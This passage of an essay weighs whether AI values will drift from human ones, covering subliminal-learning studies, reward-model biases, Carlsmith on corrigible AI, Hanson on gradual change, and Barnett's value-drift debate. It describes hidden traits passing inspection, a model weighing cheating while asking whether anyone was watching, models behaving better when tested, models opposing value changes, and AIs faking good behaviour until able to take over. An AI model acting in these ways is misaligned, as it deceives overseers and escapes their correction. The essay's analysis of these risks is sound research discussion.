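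In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues followed such a trait through ten generations. They trained a model to prefer owls and had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained a word and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Each copy then produced the numbers used to train the next. The owl-trained model mentioned owls in all its answers to questions about choosing an animal. The rate dropped to 55.6 percent in the next generation and 21.1 percent in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 attempts.

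After the first step, each generation therefore kept about 90 percent of the previous one's rate, on average. If this continued, the rate would fall below 1 percent after about thirty more generations. This loss of about 10 percent per generation is faster than the 5 percent in the earlier illustration of Hanson's view, but AIs that trained their successors on ordinary text could pass on far more than a list of numbers can. The figures may overstate how well the method works, because the team chose two of its three teachers for producing plenty of usable numbers. Another line ended when its teacher answered mostly in words.

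A model could also have a trait that didn't appear in its answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions that precede every conversation, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls. Its internal activity still leaned in the owl direction on every question, so a test of its answers alone would have missed the trait.

Subliminal learning depends heavily on how a model is trained and prompted. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used it to give one model a fondness for wolves. The model mentioned wolves in up to 97.9 percent of answers when its opening instructions matched those in training, but in only 0.9 percent when the instructions named a different AI. The effect also disappeared when the researchers retrained the whole network instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less computing power and trains a small addition to the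 network. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect by retraining a whole network, but that network was tiny by current standards.

The teacher and student models usually also need to be closely related for the trait to pass between them. Tang and colleagues compared students with controls trained on numbers generated by an unbiased model. They counted the students that favored the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did, and measured how much the trait had increased in those students.

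| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

So unrelated models can pass on a trait in this way, but weakly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo models and another family, Qwen. Qwen students that learned from an OLMo teacher with a preference for dogs named dogs 5.2 percent of the time, down from 10.1 percent before training.

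Even when the experiment works, the students may not acquire a value. As *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out, most teachers in these studies love a particular animal, so a student that keeps mentioning owls may have acquired the concept but not the fondness. The inheritance can also be inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students that picked up both the teacher's traits and related ones.

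Stronger evidence for Hanson comes from research on opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models to answer American survey questions as one group would, such as Democrats or Republicans. They then used these models to teach smaller ones, including some from other model families, with material that contained no opinion questions. The smaller models still picked up their teachers' leanings. Response styles can also persist. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that answers typical of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 were still detectable in all twelve later models it examined, even after other developers had trained them further. This similarity in style isn't evidence of shared values.

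Hanson is therefore right that models can pass on more than their makers intend. But they are no more likely to pass on love, art or law than a political bias or a preference for owls. If AIs train their successors, they may pass on any of their traits, including flaws from their own training.

### Whether further training moves models away from us

Zhang and colleagues found that training a text predictor to be a helpful assistant always moved its values, but in no consistent direction. Qwen models moved almost straight toward the human average. Early Llama models moved in a rather different direction, though later ones deviated less. OpenAI's models didn't move steadily away from the human average either, since GPT-3.5 was 1.079 from it, GPT-4o was 0.952 and GPT-5 was 0.974. Later models did give steadily more uniform answers, and about half of a sample of 21 models varied less in their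 answers than the people of any country.

Liu's team found that training can reduce variety. On the questions its training covered, if most of the examples favored one group, an even larger share of the model's answers did. This exaggeration could grow large over several generations. If each model learned from the last one's answers, and each round of training doubled the odds of the majority answer, a split of 60 to 40 would become 96 to 4 after four rounds. Liu's team did not test repeated rounds, and found that the exaggeration was smaller when models reasoned before answering. Human drift, as Hanson describes it, creates new values as well as losing old ones, whereas this process would only make minority values disappear.

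Training can also be hard to undo. Liu and colleagues could restore a balance between Democratic and Republican answers by training a model to imitate a roughly balanced set of examples. But when they used a common method that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, a balanced set left strong leanings almost intact. With some combinations of methods, no mixture of examples restored the balance. A model's earlier leanings mattered even when they could not be inferred from its current opinions. Among models that ended up leaning Republican, those that had leaned that way from the start changed 2 percent of their answers when given a prompt meant to override their views, while those that had started out neutral changed 10 percent.

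Values that a model picks up while it learns to predict text can also persist through later training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied *reward models*, which score an AI's answers during training in place of human judges. A developer had built two of these from different language models, using the same data about human preferences. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built from Google's Gemma rated versions of "Love" highest, and the one built from Llama rated versions of "Freedom" highest. The team found the same contrast across ten reward models and traced it to the original language models. When they trained their own reward models, the contrast was surprisingly durable.

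A preference for freedom over love is well within the human range. Its durability matters here because it suggests that something constrains AIs' values somewhat as the brain constrains human values. Values a model absorbs early can persist through later training, as a child's temperament persists through its upbringing. This persistence would be useful if the early values were good, but it would also make bad ones harder to remove. Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models expressed more opposition to having their values changed, as Bostrom would expect of agents with definite goals. Their results don't show that any model has tried to prevent such a change.

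These results do not settle whether the values of more capable AIs will stay as close to ours. Researchers can compare a model before and after training, but nobody has observed a model that had years to reflect on what it wanted and was free to revise its values.

### How human-like a safe AI has to be

Carlsmith takes the good behavior of current models as real evidence. He argues that a model is human-like, in the sense that matters, if it behaves in new situations roughly as a decent person would. Models' behavior comes from a tangle of mechanisms, but this doesn't count against them because the same is true of human behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a clever AI with an alien goal would hide that goal.

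Some of the evidence worries Carlsmith. Transcripts published by OpenAI and the research group Apollo give him the sense of a "strange, alien mind". In one, a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task kept returning to odd phrases about illusions and marinade, and included the question of whether anyone was watching. Models that can recognise tests may behave better during them, so their good test results are weaker evidence of how they behave otherwise.

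But Carlsmith thinks an AI can be safe without human-like motives. His argument depends on Yudkowsky's distinction between *sovereign* and *corrigible* AIs. A sovereign AI would run the future without accepting correction, so the fragility of value means its goals would have to be almost exactly right. A corrigible AI has imperfect goals but follows instructions and doesn't try to take power. Carlsmith thinks corrigible AIs can have much stranger motives without causing a disaster, and that developers should aim to build them.

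A corrigible AI can be safe because of what it refuses to do. Two bank clerks may disagree about whether a white lie is dishonest and want very different things from life, but the bank is safe as long as neither will steal. Small differences between their consciences don't matter unless they lead one clerk to think theft is acceptable.

This is persuasive as long as the refusals hold, but Carlsmith admits that they might not. An AI that badly wanted some distant outcome could look for a plan that gave it power without breaking any of its rules. An AI could also fake good behavior until it had a real chance to take over. Alien motives make both problems worse because it is harder to predict how the refusals will apply in a new case. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange minds smarter than ours to turn down power.

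No experiment has tested this directly, since no model has yet had the power to take over, and the few humans who have had such power have a poor record. If Carlsmith's plan worked, it would postpone the choice of a successor, and safe AIs could help people think about it in the meantime. Human-likeness might then matter in a different way, because an AI that advised us about the far future would face many questions that its training had not answered. Even a perfectly obedient AI could reason its way to conclusions that we would reject on reflection. In another essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith stresses that AIs should approach philosophical questions as humans would.

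### AI as a domesticated animal

Boudry's comparison of AI with dogs gives a reason to expect AI values to stay close to what people want. In a passage that a reader quotes under *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he points out that dogs meet the conditions for Darwinian evolution: they vary, pass on their features and differ in how many offspring they have. Yet most are meek and friendly instead of selfish, because breeders wanted them that way. Similarly, companies rush to correct a chatbot that encourages suicide or tells a journalist to leave his wife. Boudry notes that the pressure toward harmlessness has been so strong that some users complain the models are boring.

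The evidence on training partly supports Boudry, since developers have changed models' values a great deal, mostly in the ways they wanted. But the traits that breeders select for need not be good ones. Boudry mentions pit bulls and Rottweilers, which people have bred for aggression toward other animals, and a company or an army could want an aggressive AI too. Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe, and the student models that picked up their teacher's preference for owls without mentioning owls would have passed an inspection.

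Domestication lasts only while humans control selection. Boudry argues that they still do, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. But people have already delegated many of the smaller choices within training. Reward models determine which answers training encourages, and Christian and colleagues found that those models have values of their own. Developers also train new models on the output of old ones, which can pass on traits that nobody selected. Boudry considers house cats only partly domesticated, because most of them roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. If AIs come to do most of the training and testing of their successors, they too will be only partly domesticated, even if a human still approves each release.

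## Whether gradual change is better than an abrupt break

If AIs came to choose their own successors, their values might end up very far from ours, and so might the values of distant human descendants. Even if both ended up equally far away, the descendants' values would have changed over many centuries, by steps that most people accepted at the time, while an AI's might be that different on its first day. In the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, Scott Aaronson told Hanson that he thought the rate of change was the key factor. He said people would accept a change of 1 percent in each generation, even if it eventually led to a very different future. They would be much more worried by an abrupt takeover, like an alien invasion or the meeting of *Homo sapiens* with the other human species that it mostly wiped out.

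### Why approval at each step is not enough

The earlier calculation about AIs that copy their predecessors' values imperfectly also applies to people. If each human generation approves of 95 percent of what the next one values, after fifty generations, or about 1,250 years, we would approve of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, of what people valued. An AI that shared 8 percent of our values from the start would be no further from us than those descendants. At Aaronson's rate of 1 percent change per generation, our descendants would reach the same distance after about 250 generations, or more than 6,000 years.

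Everyone in this chain could be fairly happy with their own children, yet by the fourteenth generation we would disapprove of more than half of what people valued. Approval at each step doesn't guarantee approval across the whole chain, just as a row of paint samples can run from red to yellow even though each looks almost the same as its neighbors.

We also can't tell from approval at each step how far values will eventually drift from ours. The figure of 8 percent assumes that every value is equally likely to be lost. Suppose instead that 60 percent of our values never change and all the losses come from the other 40 percent. Each generation would still approve of 95 percent of what the next one valued, as before, but the fiftieth would share about 60 percent of our values.

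Aaronson also suggested that a line of continuity matters in itself. He has almost nothing in common with himself at the age of two, but he identifies with that child because he identifies with himself at thirty, who could identify with himself at twenty, and so on. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of chain continuity and distinguished it from connectedness, which consists of direct similarities and memories. Continuity can hold along a chain of any length, even when no connectedness remains between its two ends.

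The comparison with growing up is less reassuring than it looks, because Aaronson is looking back at the child, whereas we are asking whether to welcome descendants who don't exist yet. Few people think a two-year-old's wishes should decide what the adult will care about, but we think our own values deserve some weight. Hanson replied that AI would have continuity too, since each new version won't be very different from the one before. If he is right, a series of small steps could lead from today's chatbots to almost anything, and continuity would count in favor of whatever resulted.

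### The people alive at the time

An abrupt break could kill or dispossess everyone alive at the time, which is a strong objection to it even if the far future would be the same either way. Carlsmith treats stopping AIs from killing everyone and making the long-run future good as separate problems. Someone with no preference between human descendants and AIs in the year 5000 could still care a great deal about the more than 8 billion people alive now.

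In the 95 percent chain, nobody has to live among people who share only 8 percent of their values. Someone who lived to know their great-grandchildren would approve of about 86 percent of what those descendants valued. Older people would mostly keep their property until they died and leave it to people they had chosen. By contrast, everyone alive when an AI took over would have to deal with a very powerful agent with unfamiliar values.

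This objection is to the way successors take over, whatever kind of successors they are. It would apply to a small group of enhanced humans who seized power and killed everyone else, but not to AIs that took over gradually and let humans live out comfortable lives.

In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on AI risks by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, Hanson argued that human descendants may not be so gentle if change becomes much faster. Faster growth in human power brings faster change in values, and since people live at least as long as they used to, each sees more change in a lifetime. Older generations therefore have more reason to dislike the values of younger, more powerful people whose lives overlap with theirs. To show how little of this is specific to machines, Hanson quoted a warning about AI from the paper and replaced the words for machines with "descendants".

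If values changed fifty times as fast, the 1,250 years of change in the 95 percent chain would take only 25 years. Gradual change protects people from very different successors only if it is slow compared with a human life.

A reader of Hanson's comment replied that humans have often had different values from their ancestors, but have not typically had both the power and the desire to exterminate them. That is true, though the evidence comes from periods of much slower change. A better answer is that Hanson's argument gives us a reason to fear fast human change as well, but no reason to fear an AI takeover less. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he warns that older minds might lose their property even in a future without AI. A possible loss of property is still milder than a probable massacre, and whether AI threatens a massacre depends on the arguments about its goals.

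### Clock time and lived time

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson responds to worries about speed by measuring change in events that "key creatures" experience rather than in clock time. A society of brain emulations running a thousand times as fast as biological brains could live through the 1,250 years of the chain in fifteen months. Each generation would still have time to grow up, argue with its parents and get used to its children, so for the emulations the change would be as gradual as ours.

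This is a good reply to anyone who objects to fast change simply because it is fast. But biological humans would be living alongside the emulations, and for them the same change would take a little over a year, which is too short to raise a child or finish many court cases. If those humans also count as key creatures, we have to measure the pace of change against their lives too. The same is true of an AI that experienced a thousand years' worth of events in what was only a month for the people responsible for it.

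Hanson applies a similar idea to how much we should care about the future, saying in a remark Garfinkel quotes that altruistic discount rates should follow actual rates of change and not "arbitrary external clocks". On this view, someone who cares less about people in the distant future because they will be so different should care equally little about people next year who are just as different. This is consistent, but it concerns how much we should value the newcomers and gives no reason to care less about the people they replace.

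### Whether people could correct mistakes

Slow change gives people time to notice problems and correct them. Suppose each generation reversed half of the changes it disliked. Each would then approve of 97.5 percent of what the next one valued, and after fifty generations about 28 percent of our values would be left, instead of the 8 percent left without these corrections. The gradual route would then end closer to our values than the abrupt one. The chance of correction is therefore a reason to expect gradual change to end somewhere better. If we knew that both routes would end in the same place, it would not be a reason to prefer either.

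Hanson thinks AI could offer the same chance, because people may spend a long time reacting to what AIs do and rewarding what they like. He also told Katja Grace that we learn more by trying things than by thinking about them. If people in 1960 had spent twenty years thinking about what computers should be like before building any more, he said, they probably wouldn't have come up with much. The example works because an owner could always throw away a bad computer. People can learn from mistakes with AI the same way while they can still retrain it or switch it off. Once it could stop them, watching it longer would not help. Even before then, they would be rewarding its behavior, which might be weak evidence of its values.

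Hanson's reply amounts to a prediction that AI won't bring an abrupt break. If he is right, the case for gradual change also supports the kind of AI development he expects. Anyone who accepts that case should want the period of correction to last as long as possible and people to keep the power to make corrections.

Slow change can also make mistakes harder to see, whereas a sudden takeover would at least be obvious to everyone who survived it. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, Hanson points out that experience and thought might repair damage to our memories, abilities or beliefs, but "if our deep values change, we won't want to change them back". In the chain, the fortieth generation would correct the forty-first by its own standards, and might think it had lost nothing because nobody alive would still care about what was gone.

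By January 2025 Hanson was more worried about gradual change than his earlier advice suggests. In *Fear Change*, he argued that change can be good when people check that each change makes them better, but that much more change than they can check this way is "very bad", and its harms may take a while to appear. He worries mainly that cultures may become worse at surviving, rather than that they may come to want things we would dislike. But delayed harm is a problem in both cases, because gradual change gives people time to react only if they can tell early that something is wrong.

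### Whether Aristotle would be glad

Some changes in values come from learning, and the people who held the old values would accept them if they had learned the same things. These changes shouldn't count against the future in the way that drift does. If half the changes in each generation of the chain were of this kind, the fiftieth generation would still share only 8 percent of our current values. But it could share about 28 percent of what we would want on reflection, if the arguments behind those changes were still sound.

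Carlsmith explains why being glad that a past change happened is no evidence that the change was good. Almost anyone whom a process creates with certain values will be glad that it did not create someone with different values instead. If we made a terrible mistake and filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad too. People often defend past change by pointing out that we are glad it happened, and Hanson comes close to this when he tells Zvi Mowshowitz that we exist only because our ancestors didn't know how strange things would get and so didn't prevent it.

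Carlsmith asks instead whether the ancient Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't make our values more Greek. On one traditional view, Aristotle would be. His defense of slavery depended partly on the claim that some people are by nature unable to deliberate for themselves, and so benefit from having a master. That is an empirical claim, and evidence could have persuaded him that it was false. If he had prevented later people from abolishing slavery, he would have made a mistake by his own standards.

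Other changes might fail this test. A Greek who thought devotion to family mattered more than romance may have had no false beliefs for us to correct. Hanson says most changes in values have had little to do with argument, and he seems to think the Greeks would dislike our values even after reflection. Carlsmith points out that if we are in the same position as those Greeks, we would be horrified by our descendants' values even after we understood them fully, and it is hard to see why we should welcome that.

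The test also has to distinguish persuading someone from letting them get used to things. Aaronson mentioned a novel by Rebecca Goldstein in which Plato visits the present and quickly accepts that women are men's intellectual equals and that racism is bad. Aaronson found that implausible, but thought our world might seem ordinary to Plato after ten years. But ten years among slaveholders might make slavery seem ordinary to one of us, and that would not be evidence in its favor. Plato's approval would mean more if he could give reasons for it that he would have accepted before he came.

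Sound reasons for each step in a long series of changes can together justify the whole series, which approval at each step cannot. If each generation had a sound argument for every change it made, someone could take Aristotle through the arguments in order, as a student works through a long proof. He might need much less than 1,250 years. So learning doesn't have to be slow, and an AI that reached surprising moral views by good reasoning could in principle explain them to us in the same way. It could also be very good at persuading us of falsehoods, so we would need an independent way to check its arguments. If an AI took over abruptly, people might not be able to examine its reasons beforehand.

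### If human drift is as bad as people fear

Even if human descendants drifted until we found nothing of value in their world, Hanson would let them choose what to become. He told Grace that our ancestors took the same risk with us, and that trying to reduce it seemed neither feasible nor fair. He extends this freedom to AIs. In Quillette, he describes the alignment demanded by people who fear AI as total and eternal enslavement or mind control.

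Mowshowitz asked how bad things would have to get before Hanson wished that nobody had built AI. He pointed out that someone whose grandchild wasted an inheritance might be a little sad, or might wish the grandchild had never been born. Hanson answered that he would wish it if the future were worse than one in which humans lived for some number of years more and then died out. He found such judgments very hard to make, but said he would be disappointed by a universe that was uniform in every direction. So even Hanson would not approve of every choice his descendants might make, which gives him some reason to influence them beforehand.

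Carlsmith thinks we would then have a reason to guide human change as well as AI, and he denies that this is brainwashing. In his example, a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips, but you can divert it to another button that will create Bill, who has ordinary moral principles. If you divert it, Sally never exists, so nobody has brainwashed her. Carlsmith also says that guiding the future needn't mean making today's opinions permanent, since we would want to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection.

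The boulder is a good comparison for choosing how to train an AI that nobody has built yet, or perhaps for choosing between embryos. It doesn't fit most of the ways societies guide values, because schools, laws and advertising change the minds of people who already exist and can reasonably object. A government that used such methods to keep everyone's values within limits for a thousand years would be what Hanson calls a "value totalitarian". He is wary of the power this would require, but concedes that the idea deserves a place among the possible responses.

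Another difference between AIs and children is that developers have to choose an AI's data and training. Parents can raise a child in the usual way without any plan for its values, and the child will have a human brain whatever they do. The person who reposted Hanson's 2012 comment argued that if one method would produce a friendly AI and another an unfriendly one, choosing the first is no more brainwashing than choosing the second. So even someone who thinks we should mostly leave our descendants alone has to decide what kind of AI to build, or decide not to build one.

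Garfinkel doubts that any generation has ever really chosen the future. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that this would bring large states, stricter social hierarchies and widespread slavery. He thinks nobody will get to choose while strong competition or random drift continues. AI might offer a rare opportunity to take control, if people could coordinate and make some arrangements permanent. Garfinkel adds that missing this opportunity would be bad only if the people who took it would have chosen something better than the default. Even if AIs did what their users wanted, humanity could miss the opportunity for political reasons, much as the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons failed for reasons that had little to do with engineering.

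Even if gradual drift in human values and an AI takeover would be equally bad in the long run, the takeover is more urgent. Fifty generations could study the drift and try to do something about it, although their own values would be changing meanwhile. People would have no such opportunity after an AI had taken over.

### Whether aligning the first AIs would be enough

Matthew Barnett, whose case for parity between humans and AIs appeared earlier, has argued that solving alignment might only postpone the loss of our values. He made this argument in the comments on *Saying the quiet part out loud*, a LessWrong post about whether to accept more risk from AI to live long enough to benefit from it. Some commenters thought the risk was indefensible because every future generation is at stake. Barnett replied that estimates of more than 10⁵⁰ future lives usually assume someone will lock in good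 values before civilization spreads through the universe. Without that, he argued, values would keep drifting after the first AIs, and beings that didn't share ours would settle the stars anyway.

Ben Pace answered that it would be absurd to tell Alice, a ten-year-old about to be hit by a car, that her life isn't really at stake because she will be a different person in twenty years. Barnett objected that growing up is a mild change, whereas he was comparing one very bad outcome with another. Pace thought this conflated two cases. In one, people become richer and come to want different things. In the other, developers grow something alien by training it to do well on measures such as stock prices and predicting text, and it eventually overthrows us. Barnett asked why later AIs could not produce equally dramatic changes if the first ones could be so dangerous.

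Pace then changed the story so that Bob tells Alice she may well die later of cancer, or choke on an olive. Barnett said that for his purposes Alice should be ninety, since she would then probably die within a few years anyway. The disagreement is largely about how long a civilization with aligned AI would have before drift ruined it, and neither offered an estimate.

Another participant objected that Barnett had only added a second catastrophe to avoid. Barnett agreed that people would need to solve value drift as well, but didn't know how, and feared that a strict global regime to stop it could be worse than the drift. Someone else doubted that drift could continue against the will of whoever controlled the computers. That may be right if aligned AIs are powerful enough to stop drift, but people would then have to decide which changes in values the AIs should prevent.

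Barnett is right that aligning the first AIs would not by itself keep later ones aligned. His conclusion that it might not have astronomical value is much less well supported. Suppose that surviving the first AIs with our values intact gave people a 10 percent chance of eventually solving drift. The expected number of future lives would still be 10⁴⁹, a tenth of 10⁵⁰. The chance would have to be as low as about one in 10⁴⁰ before that number fell to the number of people alive today. Barnett questioned whether the 10⁵⁰ figure was relevant, and a modest chance of solving drift is enough to make it relevant. Many people also distrust calculations in which one enormous number outweighs almost any doubt, but that is a different objection from Barnett's.

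He also argued that if advanced AI could cure aging, delaying it to improve the chance of alignment could mean that billions of people die who might have lived. People who want to protect the living should take this seriously, but how much delay is justified depends on how likely an early AI would be to kill those same people.
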